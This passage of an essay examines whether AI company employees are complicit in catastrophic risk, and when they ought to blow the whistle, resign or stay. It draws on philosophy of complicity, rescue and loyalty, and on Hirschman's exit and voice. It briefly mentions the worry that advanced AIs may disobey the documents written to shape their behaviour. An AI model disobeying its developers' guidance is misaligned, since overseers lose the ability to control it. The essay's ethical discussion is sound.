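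The airmen meant to bomb Dresden, whereas AI researchers jointly intend to build a more capable model, not to cause a catastrophe. On Kutz's principle, the researchers share responsibility for building it and for knowingly exposing other people to the risk, but the principle doesn't settle whether exposing people to that risk is wrong.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher, treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Roughly, they multiply three things: how bad the main wrong is, how much the person contributed, and how responsible she is for contributing. Her responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew that she was contributing, and knew that what she contributed to was wrong. They then add something if she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. Because the factors multiply, a tiny contribution to an enormous wrong can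 be worse than a large contribution to a minor one. If 5,000 people shared equally in a disaster that killed all eight billion people, each share would be 1.6 million deaths. Kutz would say that even this understates each person's responsibility, because responsibility for a joint act isn't divided among the participants.

Lepora and Goodin emphasize knowledge in judging complicity. If Coxon was right that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes better than OpenAI's, then Anthropic's staff are also more complicit, unless their worry leads them to act. Understanding less would partly excuse OpenAI's staff, though less so for anyone who has avoided thinking about the subject.

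Some philosophers also argue that a small contribution to an outcome counts even if the outcome would have happened anyway. Katz argues that each purchase from a company that does wrong contributes causally to the wrong, even when so many other people are buying that the outcome would be the same without it. The argument is easier to accept when applied to AI researchers, because their code is in the model.

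### George the chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a young chemist called George who can't find work. He has small children and poor health, and his wife has to work to support the family. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will push the research along faster.

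A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, seems bound to tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and there would be fewer weapons. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around. If he must drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have better consequences, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and he loses what Williams calls his integrity.

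Many AI employees have heard a version of the colleague's argument, which is the main argument for staying at the company. George's case shows that a person can reasonably reject it. An engineer who quits because she thinks the work is wrong isn't being squeamish, even if her replacement turns out to be worse.

But Williams's defense of George's refusal doesn't show that anyone in George's place must refuse. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with research into these weapons, and if she were the chemist, integrity would give her no reason to decline. The people the weapons might kill would also be entitled to ask why George's convictions matter more than their lives. George's integrity is a good reason to allow him to leave, but to establish that he has a *duty* to leave, we must also show that the work wrongs somebody.

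### The charge against AI employees

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes that claim bluntly. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) says that anyone who works at one of these companies is "probably just a henchman for a supervillain megaproject". She was addressing effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, many of whom had joined AI companies to make the technology safer. In 2016 she thought that, on balance, safety-minded people should go to OpenAI. She thinks everything had changed by the time ChatGPT appeared, because the product was so valuable and the companies were plainly racing. She argues that a company of a thousand people would influence a new recruit, who would have no influence on it.

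When a commenter asked what would happen if effective altruists all left at once, Elmore answered that almost nothing would change at the companies. This would defeat her argument if complicity depended on making a difference, which Kutz denies. She thinks the greater harm is that people outside the companies stop speaking about the danger because they have signed confidentiality agreements, hope to be hired, or defer to friends who work there.

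Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Elmore, said that working at a frontier company can also give people a better platform, because they know more and outsiders can see that they do. Coxon's resignation supports this, since fewer people would probably have seen his posts if he had never worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. But Coxon used his platform by leaving, which is what Elmore wants everyone to do.

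The charge is most pointed against people who share Elmore's view of the danger. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, although he thought technology like Anthropic's had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* quotes Elmore's response, "Sellout." A forum discussion, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, includes the same complaint against people who see at least a 10% chance of everyone dying but still take a salary from the companies.

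William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a human can. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he imagines himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project, watching the aftermath of Hiroshima and knowing that he had "some small share of the responsibility". One of his principles is that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.

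Saunders thinks benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be overwhelming, but ten times might be, if the estimate isn't likely to be wrong by a factor of ten. Independent people must also check the case for going ahead, and testers should have tried hard to make the system do dangerous things and failed. If the testers succeed, and the developers patch that one behaviour without understanding it, he thinks the risk is unacceptable, because nobody knows how many similar problems remain. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he says that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of this would probably have been too high to justify the first test. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI is at least a hundred times higher.

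Complicity arguments must identify a wrong that employees contribute to, and Saunders's principle provides one. People who expose everyone else to a serious risk of death, without consent and without good evidence that the risk is worth it, do wrong even if nothing happens, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has done wrong. If AI companies are doing this, their engineers are contributing to a wrong now, whether or not a catastrophe follows. This holds even though racing to build powerful AI mostly breaks no law and, unlike skipping Hanna's test, need not break a promise.

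### Does it bind safety researchers too?

Employees who make models larger and more capable are the clearest example of participants. It is harder to classify a researcher who joined to make the models safer, since she seems to be reducing the danger her colleagues create.

In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen argues that safety researchers at AI companies are complicit too. Their techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn those models into products, and their research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building new ones. Managers can also order them to do work they never signed up for. Ellen also describes "safety-washing", in which a respected safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers, so the researchers' good reputations contribute to further scaling.

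A staff member at 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers with social impact, replied that the organisation disagreed because it thinks a job at one of these companies can be the best step for some people, even in roles outside safety. Ellen pointed out that 80,000 Hours has an article urging readers to take enormous care before joining a company that "might be a huge force for harm", yet links directly to the vacancies on its job board.

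Ellen is right that safety work can make a company look better than it is, but this hardly makes a safety researcher as complicit as the people scaling up the models. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* argues that, in general, people in a hierarchy differ in their power to resist a wrong, and that different contributions carry different degrees of responsibility. A researcher whose tests have delayed a release has reduced the danger. Ellen's description better fits a researcher whose reports appear in every launch announcement but have never changed a decision. A safety researcher who wants to know where she stands could ask when her company last did something expensive because of her team's findings, and she should worry if she can't think of an example after several years.

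An employee may be complicit in one thing and not in another. If she finds a flaw in a model, she does nothing wrong by fixing it. But if she then lets the company say publicly that the model is safe, when she knows that the fix covers only the cases she tried, she has joined in misleading people.

### Does leaving end it?

An employee who resigns stops contributing, but her earlier contributions remain, and the company will go on using her methods. Coxon's work, for example, is still in the models he was warning about.

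Davis's conditions leave it unclear whether a former employee has a duty to reveal what she knows. On a strict reading she has none, because she is no longer a member of the organisation, but then anyone could escape the duty by resigning, which would be absurd. His fourth condition suggests that she still has the duty, since her past work may still contribute to the wrong if she stays silent. It makes more sense to say that the duty lasts as long as her contribution does.

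Ordinary morality supports this. Someone who leaves a hole in a pavement has to warn pedestrians, and stopping digging doesn't end that duty. American law applies the same idea when it says that someone who innocently injures another person may owe them help. An AI researcher who believed the work was safe and has since changed her mind is in a similar position. She may not be to blame, but she owes the people at risk more than a stranger does.

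Saunders meant to leave OpenAI mostly quietly, to avoid causing problems for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. He changed his mind because of the company's exit agreements, under which departing employees risked losing their vested equity if they criticised it. If past work leaves a person with a duty to warn, Saunders had a reason to speak before he saw those agreements. How much he had to say would depend on what he knew. Someone with no inside information can fulfil the duty by saying honestly why they left.

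### If the company makes the world safer

Anthropic's defenders believe that someone will build dangerous AI regardless, and that it had better be a careful company. Suppose they are right, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 12 percent if Anthropic closes and 10 percent if it stays in the race, with 4 of those 10 points coming from Anthropic's own models. Its engineers would then be contributing to a 4 percent chance of killing everyone, while also helping to lower the total risk by 2 points.

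This looks like the excuse that failed for Franz, the SS officer whose colleague would have tortured the prisoner anyway, but Franz's victim gained nothing from having Franz do it. In the imagined case, Anthropic protects the same people it endangers, and each of them is less likely to die because it exists. They would have reason to agree to this if asked. On those figures, it is hard to say that the company is wronging them, so Davis's third condition fails and the engineers have no duty under his theory.

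Lepora and Goodin leave room for a less comfortable defence of staying, one that admits complicity. They discuss the refugee camps in Zaire after the 1994 Rwandan genocide, where the killers had taken control and were diverting aid. Aid workers knew that feeding the refugees also helped the killers regroup. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other sections stayed longer. In their view, an aid worker who stayed was complicit in something terrible but might still have been right to stay. An engineer at a careful AI company could say the same of herself, though she would have to keep checking that it was still true.

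Nobody knows that the risk is 12 percent without Anthropic and 10 percent with it, and the people most confident of something similar own shares in the company. By Saunders's standard, an improvement that small would need far better evidence than anyone has, examined by disinterested people. Shutting down is also the wrong baseline. Saunders says that anyone who races because a rival would be worse must seriously try the alternatives, starting with negotiation, and keep checking how close the rival is. A company could lower the risk compared with shutting down and still be doing wrong if it could have lowered it much further by seeking an agreement to slow down.

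### Resigning and speaking

Davis offered complicity as a reason to blow the whistle, but it is more directly a reason to quit. If an engineer's work contributes to a serious wrong, the obvious remedy is to stop doing the work. She has to speak only when her silence would also contribute to the wrong, for example because the company is using her results to mislead people or her past work is still putting them at risk.

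A bystander, by contrast, has a duty to speak out but not to resign. The canteen cook should ring the regulator, but the missing test gives him no reason to stop cooking. If Hanna tells the regulator everything and it does nothing, she may have done all that a rescuer could, but she is still an accomplice if she then helps to release the model. Even if she has only Coxon's fear about the race, she could still be obliged to leave.

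The two duties can also conflict. Suppose Hanna suspects that the company has been skipping tests for years, and thinks she could prove it if she stayed for another six months. As a rescuer she should probably stay, because the proof might protect many people and nobody outside can get it. But during those months she would be helping to build the next model. She could ask for a transfer to less harmful work while she collects the records. If the company refuses, a few weeks of ordinary work seem justified to get evidence that a regulator could use. Six months is harder to defend, especially if her shares vest in the fifth month, which would give her a financial reason to stay.

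## The case that speaking out is allowed but not required

People who admire a whistleblower rarely think badly of every colleague who kept quiet. They seem to see her the way most of us see a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the men around him, an example the philosopher J. O. Urmson used in 1958. The soldier's act is magnificent, but nobody could have told him he had to do it. Perhaps an AI employee who gives up her career to warn the public also does something magnificent that she was not required to do.

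Boot (2022) explains in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* that it is tempting to see speaking out as allowed but not required because employers demote, bully and fire whistleblowers, and some whistleblowers go to prison. But in his earlier work on civil servants, Boot argued that obligations to remedy wrongdoing are not "optional excellences", and that people deserve blame for ignoring them unless other moral reasons are stronger.

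On a milder view, an employee who sees a danger has an imperfect duty, meaning they must do something about it but may choose what. Speaking out is one way to fulfill that duty.

### A moral duty without a law

Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010), in *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle*, examine how far the comparison with the good Samaritan holds for whistleblowers. They accept that a moral duty to blow the whistle may be defensible, but they object to turning it into law.

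Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu sort the rights and duties involved in whistleblowing into justice and benevolence. Roughly, justice covers what people can claim from one another by right, and benevolence covers doing good to others or preventing harm to them. Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the company of misusing copyrighted material, and EDHEC's *Rethinking Whistleblowing* (2026) lists him among whistleblowers. A law against punishing people for disclosures like his would be a matter of justice, while a law that punished his colleagues for failing to make one would enforce benevolence. They observe that arguments for legislation began with justice and now tend to spread into benevolence. They think a legal duty to blow the whistle would have to meet three criteria and meets none of them.

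Such a law would have to specify who should know what. At Hanna's company, several hundred people might have access to the records of the missing biology test. Some never looked, some saw a blank field and took it for a software glitch, and the canteen cook found the gap by accident. If the law punished only people who knew the test was missing, employees would learn to avoid the records. If it also punished people who ought to have known, it would have to define which of the several hundred those are.

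The French and Vermont rescue laws excuse people who would endanger themselves by helping, so a law modelled on them that required whistleblowing would also have to make reporting safe or excuse many employees. A state can forbid a company to fire Hanna, but it can't do much about colleagues who stop having lunch with her or other companies that never return her calls.

Finally, the law would have to deal adequately with people whose concerns turn out to be wrong. If silence is an offence, nervous employees will report everything, and regulators will have to find the real dangers among the misunderstandings. Honest mistakes can also harm the person who makes them. *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (2011) describes an American employee who reported a single incident of harassment. The court refused to protect him from retaliation because one incident is usually not enough to break the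 law, so he could not reasonably have believed that it did. If a legal duty to report were combined with that standard, an employee could break the law by staying quiet but lawfully lose her job for speaking.

These objections are strong against a duty that covers everyone in an industry, but weaker against a narrow one. Many countries require teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse, and commonly protect those who report honestly but turn out to be wrong. A law could similarly require the head of testing at an AI company to tell a regulator about any test that the company promised but didn't run. The law would make clear who is responsible for knowing what, and an honest mistake about whether a test took place is unlikely. The head of testing would still run some risk, though colleagues may find it harder to resent someone for a report the law required.

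None of this settles what Hanna morally owes. A legislature has to write one rule for everybody and punish those who break it, whereas Hanna can consider her savings, her evidence and who is likely to listen. Her moral duty depends partly on whether whistleblowing is a matter of benevolence, which usually leaves people some choice about whom to help and when. *The nature and limits of the duty of rescue* classifies easy rescue as a duty of justice instead, but it ties that duty to direct physical encounters, so an AI researcher's duty to warn the public would probably still come under benevolence. A researcher whose own work adds to the danger has much less choice, because not harming people is a matter of justice.

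### Promises and loyalty

An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement makes a promise, and breaking a promise needs a good reason, even when it was made to a company. Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits* gives two reasons why professionals owe their clients confidentiality. It builds trust, and it respects clients' autonomy, because people shouldn't have to surrender their privacy to get help they need. Trust also matters inside AI companies, because researchers will argue more frankly about a model's flaws if they don't expect the argument to appear in the press. Autonomy is much less relevant, because a company with an untested model isn't a person who has to reveal private information to get help.

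Secrecy can also protect the public. If Hanna's files explained how an earlier model had helped someone work with a dangerous virus, publishing them could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Leaked training methods could help a rival go faster, which is bad if the race between companies is the problem. Hanna therefore has reason to be careful about what she discloses and to whom, but these risks don't justify hiding the fact that nobody ran the test from a regulator.

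Hanna's promise to her employer can't oblige her to hide a serious danger. Suppose a friend makes you promise to keep a secret, then tells you he has just sold his car to a stranger without mentioning that the brakes are failing. You should warn the buyer, because your friend had no right to ask for silence about that, and the buyer, whose life is at risk, never agreed to it. In the same way, Hanna and her employer can't sign away other people's claim to a warning. Where the danger is slight or doubtful, the promise counts for more. It usually gives her no reason to hide her opinions, since Coxon said what he feared without revealing anything non-public about either company's practices.

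The business ethicist Ronald Duska argued in 1985 that nobody can owe loyalty to a company, which would mean that loyalty can't demand more of employees than their contract does. According to *Loyalty in business?* (2002), he reasoned that loyalty belongs only in relationships that require people to make sacrifices without expecting anything in return, and a job doesn't require that. Employers therefore have no right to demand loyalty, according to EBSCO's summary. Ewin, in *Corporate Loyalty*, says that loyalty can make it possible for people to trust each other but is not always a virtue.

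*Loyalty in business?* disputes this argument, and Duska's standard does look too strict, since friends also expect something back from each other and can still be loyal. But this doesn't help employers much, because several people who believe in loyalty at work also think it leaves room for whistleblowing. Larmer argues that the two are entirely compatible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an organisation can forfeit people's loyalty by failing seriously. Lewis (2011), in *Whistleblowing in a changing legal climate*, argues that laws protecting whistleblowers should change how we view loyalty at work. That seems right, since an employer can hardly call employees disloyal for using a right the law gives them.

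Duska's argument doesn't address loyalty to colleagues. Hanna may owe nothing to a corporation, but her manager may have trained her, and her friends may own shares that will fall if the story gets out. She has good reason to tell them before she tells a regulator, and to leave out names the regulator doesn't need. But she would find it hard to explain to the people at risk why her friends' shares were a reason to let the release go ahead.

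### How much a duty can demand

According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, Duska set loyalty aside and thought the real conflict was between what the whistleblower owes society and what he owes himself. In *Whistle-blowing and morality*, Bouville (2007) complains that codes of engineering ethics compare the duty to the public with the duty to the employer but leave out the interests of the engineer, who stands to lose her career.

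Bouville argues that people who blame employees for staying silent are demanding a sacrifice that they don't make themselves. They say an employee must ruin herself to save others, yet they don't sell everything they own and give the proceeds to famine relief. Bouville doesn't either, though he says this would save more lives than any whistleblower has saved.

He also argues that it is inconsistent to call whistleblowing a duty and whistleblowers heroes, because a hero does more than duty requires. On this view, if Coxon was a hero, he was free to stay. But we admire firefighters for entering burning buildings even though it is their duty.

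The comparison with famine relief is harder to answer, but charity differs from whistleblowing. Hunger continues even after one donor has given everything, so a duty to answer every appeal would take over a person's life. Rulli and Millum warn that even rescues that each ask little of the rescuer may place enormous demands on individuals if everyone who needs rescue has a claim to it. Few people ever have to decide whether to report an untested AI model, and even fewer face that decision more than once. Also, anyone with money can give to famine relief, while Hanna may be one of a handful of people who can prove that nobody ran the test.

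The size of the harm matters too. If the owner of an expensive sports car must wreck it to save one child, it would be odd if Hanna were allowed to keep quiet to protect a few years' salary when thousands of lives were at stake. There may still be a limit to what anyone must give up, however many people are in danger. A highly paid engineer with savings is probably far from that limit, but a colleague who supports her parents and whose visa depends on the job might be close to it.

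It is hard to require people to give up their careers to give a warning that nobody will act on, however large the harm. Vie (2020) used a survey of researchers to argue that codes of conduct should not impose a formal duty to report scientific misconduct, because reporting can seem both very risky and unlikely to succeed. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, doubt that anyone would act on a tip was a deterrent in at least 40 percent of cases, and retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43 percent. This objection does little to excuse Hanna, who has proof and a regulator that can delay the release. It is a much stronger excuse for someone who has only Coxon's worry about the race and would give up just as much with far less hope of changing anything.

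An engineer who quits a well-paid AI job to found a start-up may lose as much money as one who resigns in protest, but it doesn't seem to follow that she must make the same sacrifice to protest. *Risky rescues revisited* argues similarly that a climber can have good personal reasons for risking his life on a mountain without being obliged to run a comparable risk to rescue a stranger. The engineer should still admit that she would rather spend her money on something else. Bouville thinks people in her position too often claim a duty to their families when they mean that they don't want to sacrifice their careers.

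### Whose job it is to judge the danger

An employee might also say that judging dangers to the public is not her job. Regulators can hear from every side, hire experts and be held accountable for their decisions. A board can at least see the whole company. A researcher who acts on her own estimate of the risk is accountable to nobody. De George defended the Pinto engineers on similar grounds.

*Collectivizing Rescue Obligations in Bioethics* gives some support to this view. It criticises the habit of treating rescues as random, unavoidable events between individuals, and argues for also considering the role of society and its institutions. If children fall into the same pond every summer, the town should put up a fence rather than rely on passers-by to rescue them. Dangerous AI models are a similar recurring problem, because companies will predictably keep releasing new ones.

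But regulators and boards can't judge a danger they don't know about. In *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values*, Eva Tsahuridu cites a study of 1,843 workplace frauds in more than 100 countries. Tips first exposed 40 percent of them, compared with 15 percent for management reviews and 14 percent for internal audits. Employees supplied about half of the tips, so they exposed more frauds than either reviews or audits did. Regulators probably depend on insiders at least as much to learn about skipped safety tests, because a skipped test doesn't leave the kind of trail that stolen money often leaves in someone else's accounts.

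If Hanna tells the regulator that nobody ran the biology test, she isn't taking over its job, because it still decides whether the company may release the model. The argument is stronger if the regulator has read her logs and, after a proper review, allowed the release. She may disagree, but she then has a good reason not to campaign in the newspapers. A board deserves less deference, because the company it runs expects to profit from the release.

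Someone with Coxon's worry may have no one to defer to if no public body has the job of deciding how fast the whole industry should go. But she also has no secret that such a body would need, so the view that each person may choose how to help is most plausible in cases like hers.

### When speaking is cheap

Hanna's situation is very different before she has told anyone. She can report the missing test to her manager without breaking a confidence, bypassing the board or, usually, giving up her career. The arguments for a right to stay silent offer almost no support for keeping it from him. Most employers also require such reports. *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* found that 96.6 percent of a sample of American corporate codes of ethics make reporting misconduct a duty.

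Reporting a danger internally can be riskier than it looks. Almost 45 percent of the codes also say that the company can dismiss employees at will, and courts often refuse to enforce a promise not to retaliate when a code includes such a disclaimer. If Hanna has watched her manager push out the last person who complained, she might sensibly avoid reporting to him. But she could report anonymously, which about three-quarters of the codes allow for at least some violations.

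Hanna has even less choice when someone asks her directly. An imperfect duty to help may let her choose when to volunteer information, but it doesn't permit her to lie. If a board member asks whether the model passed all its tests and she falsely says yes, she is helping to deceive the people who could stop the release. She can tell a journalist that she isn't free to discuss it, but she can't reasonably say that to the board member, who is entitled to know.

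People also ask AI employees for their opinions. A student considering joining the company might ask Hanna privately whether she believes its work is safe. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks wrote publicly about the risk of human extinction while working at Anthropic, so an honest private answer is unlikely to end anyone's career there. If Hanna thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and tells the student not to worry, she can't excuse herself by saying that nobody is obliged to be a hero.

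## The case for staying inside

Hanna could tell the student that the danger is real and still encourage them to take the job. Many people at the companies building advanced AI fear it, and work there because they think they can do more about the danger from inside than from outside. If they are right, an employee who resigns for fear of a catastrophe may make one slightly more likely.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

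The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it by speaking up, which he called voice.

Hirschman asked why Nigeria's railways performed so badly even though trucks were taking their business. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, he concluded that the companies with cargo to ship, which would have complained loudest, had quickly switched to trucks. The government subsidised the railways, so the managers didn't much mind the lost revenue. Hirschman thought public schools could decline the same way if the parents who cared most about education moved their children to private ones. In a reprinted extract, Hirschman (1994) writes that voice is "fatally weakened" when the most quality-conscious customers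 or the most valuable members leave.

Suppose 20 of the 100 people who can influence an AI company's release date are seriously worried about safety. If all 20 resign, the company could be left with nobody to argue for a delay, and it could replace them with people who weren't put off by whatever made them leave. Even one resignation would leave the other 19 a little more isolated and perhaps more likely to resign too.

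But the railways could do without their lost customers, while AI companies badly want good researchers. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company will notice when one of them leaves, but it may hardly notice anyone else leaving unless they say publicly why they went. Similarly, City Ethics says that government officials' resignations have little or no effect on a poor ethical environment unless the officials keep speaking out afterwards. Hirschman thought that a spectacular enough exit came close to being voice, and a public resignation such as Coxon's is both exit and voice.

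AI employees often give up more by leaving than by speaking up. Leaving can mean losing shares worth a fortune, whereas objecting at a meeting may cause only brief awkwardness. In a later essay, Hirschman recalls having assumed the opposite, that leaving is generally free while speaking up takes time, effort and sometimes money.

In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty makes people slower to leave and so more inclined to first try "voice," or raising objections from within. But managers listen more to an employee who might resign than to one who obviously never would, so staying works best for employees who are willing to resign.

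Hirschman also considered organisations that go on harming people after they leave. Someone who stops buying a bad car no longer drives it, but a researcher who leaves an AI company can still die in a catastrophe its models cause. She therefore has a reason to stay and fight, which the car buyer lacks. That reason can also trap her. Hirschman noticed that the worse such an organisation gets, the more strongly its members feel they must stay to prevent the worst.

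### Resigning from public office

Government officials faced this choice long before AI researchers did. Dobel (1999), in *The ethics of resigning*, starts from the promise officials make to live up to the obligations of their office. The promise presumes that they can keep promises, do the work competently, and be effective. If any of these stops being true, they have a strong moral reason to resign. Dobel also thinks that being free to resign gives officials leverage and helps them decide what they will not do.

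On this view, an official who loses one argument may still have good reason to stay if she can do the job honestly and still has some influence, but she has much less reason once nobody consults her. Mayors seem to think this way too. *Why Do Korean Elected Mayors Resign?* (2020) applied Dobel's model to 178 resignations and found that inability to influence decisions was among the most common reasons.

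Most AI employees have not promised the public anything, but Dobel's question about effectiveness applies to them too. Hanna's manager, head of safety and board have all refused to run the biology test. She may still influence other matters, but she can't justify staying by citing influence over this release.

People who stay are bad at noticing when they have stopped being effective. In 1968 James Thomson, a former US official who had worked on Asia policy, asked why so many officials who thought the Vietnam War was wrong had not protested more forcefully. His answer, quoted in Ryan's *Ethics and Resignation*, was that they were inclined to stay silent, "to live to fight another day". They gave way on one issue to be effective on a later one.

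Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. An official who saves her influence for something important can always imagine a more important decision next year. Thomson also saw how administrations tamed their dissenters. A known doubter would get a regular turn to make the case against the war. He felt he had done his duty, his colleagues felt they had heard both sides, and the bombing continued. A safety team that presents its concerns before every release, and never delays one, could be in the same position.

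### A seat at the table

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has argued for having a seat "at the table" where people decide how AI develops. In 2026 he used his position to promote an industry-funded AI watchdog that would answer to the US government. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other AI companies and European officials. The heads of rival companies would have had less reason to listen to a professor with the same proposal.

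The argument for staying is strongest for people like Hassabis, who have a say in important decisions. An engineer three levels below him may never meet anyone who decides when to release a model. But Hassabis also runs one of the companies in the race, so his influence has to do enough good to make up for his part in it.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith, whom Elmore called a sellout, gives an unusually full defence of joining Anthropic as an employee. His job would be to help write the document that describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have. He acknowledges the serious objection that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey such documents, however well written they are. But he thinks that a model could also cause a catastrophe while following badly written instructions, and that the work suits his background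 as a philosopher. He also expected to learn a great deal about how companies make decisions, after years of writing about AI from a distance.

Carlsmith tentatively disagrees with people who say nobody should work for Anthropic because it makes the world more dangerous. He thinks a frontier company can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as studying the most advanced models, sharing credible evidence of danger, and supporting good regulation. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing these things at great cost to its business.

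Carlsmith adds that he might be right to work there even if the company does more harm than good. By default, an employee of a harmful organisation should expect to help it do more harm. But her own work may do enough good to outweigh that harm, and he thinks this is true of some people he knows at AI companies.

He concedes in his post that no company has an adequate plan for making this technology safe, and he puts the chance that it destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence yet. One commenter said the post read as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic.

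That isn't quite fair, because most of these concessions are about what the world ought to do, while Carlsmith was deciding what one person should do in a world that hasn't done it. The same commenter made a better objection, that Carlsmith could have worked against the race from outside, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith thinks restraining AI development is extremely important, but that working on it from outside the companies isn't always best. He also says he might do more valuable work elsewhere, but declines to explain his thinking on that. His post therefore makes a decent case that joining Anthropic can do good, but a weaker one that it does more good than the best alternative.

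### If she leaves, who takes her place?

The forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges AI employees to quit. Someone who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50 percent replied that they should probably stay, because a replacement would most likely be almost as good at making AI more capable but would care far less about the danger. They argued that humanity would have a better chance if worried employees stayed, so that many of them could one day press their bosses to pause.

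The argument for staying depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if an employee left. A simple model shows how much it depends on this, measuring danger in units of hazard, where one unit might be a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

If the employee stays, her ordinary work adds hazard *a*. If she leaves, a replacement adds the same hazard with probability *r*. So staying adds only (1 − *r*)*a* to what would have happened without her. Staying also gives her a probability *q* of using her influence to remove hazard *i*, which is worth *qi* on average. If she leaves and speaks out, there is a probability *p* that this removes hazard *v*, which is worth *pv* on average. Staying does more good when

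*qi* − (1 − *r*)*a* > *pv*

Nobody has measured these quantities, so these numbers are only illustrative. If *a* = 1, *q* = 0.1, *i* = 5, *p* = 0.02 and *v* = 10, her inside influence is worth 0.5 on average and her public warning is worth 0.2.

| Chance that a replacement does the same work (*r*) | Hazard removed by staying | Hazard removed by leaving and speaking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
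| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Stay |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Stay |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Equal |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Leave |

So a modest change in replaceability reverses the answer. The answer is just as sensitive to her influence. At *r* = 0.8, she should stay if she has a 10 percent chance of using her influence successfully, and leave if she has a 7 percent chance. I doubt anyone can tell a 10 percent chance from a 7 percent chance by thinking about her own job.

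The model also sets the replacement's good influence at zero. If the replacement had even a 5 percent chance of removing the same hazard, staying at *r* = 0.8 would be worth only 0.1, and she should leave. The forum reply therefore holds only if the next person would care far less than she does.

The strength of the case for staying varies a lot between jobs. A safety researcher may add almost no hazard, and if so, it hardly matters who would replace her. An engineer who trains larger models and has no say in company policy adds hazard every day and removes very little. Star researchers are harder to replace, which counts in favour of leaving, but they also have more influence inside the company and a bigger audience outside it. Alexander Turner's campaign against a military contract at Google DeepMind is one test of how much influence a respected researcher has.

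Staying also keeps open the option of resigning later, an advantage the formula leaves out. An employee who resigns can rarely get her old influence back. But if the danger is only two years away, delaying a warning by a year may make it much less useful.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover attacked a related excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each plainly does harm. Suppose each instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers all go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, even though nobody can detect that share.

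An AI engineer therefore can't assume she adds no danger just because thousands of people work on the same model. Glover's example is less useful against the argument that a replacement would do the work anyway, because if one bandit stays home and another man takes the hundred beans he would have stolen, the villagers are no better off.

Employees are harder to replace when they leave together, though. A company could probably replace one engineer within weeks, but it would struggle to replace 300 at once. Each of the 300 could be right that leaving alone would achieve little, even if leaving together would achieve a lot. The model also includes only outcomes, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks the work makes her complicit in a wrong.

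### Staying and speaking publicly

In the model, the employee chooses between staying and speaking, but some people do both. When Coxon resigned, several of his colleagues at Anthropic backed him in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk and, as Nolan reports, added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that researchers can push AI models to behave better but can't yet align them reliably. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

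These statements probably made Coxon harder to dismiss. A company can suggest that a former employee is bitter or out of date, but it can hardly say that about the people who run its safety research. But anyone who says her employer might kill everybody will be asked why she still works there. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. This explains the companies' behaviour better than it explains any one person's decision to stay.

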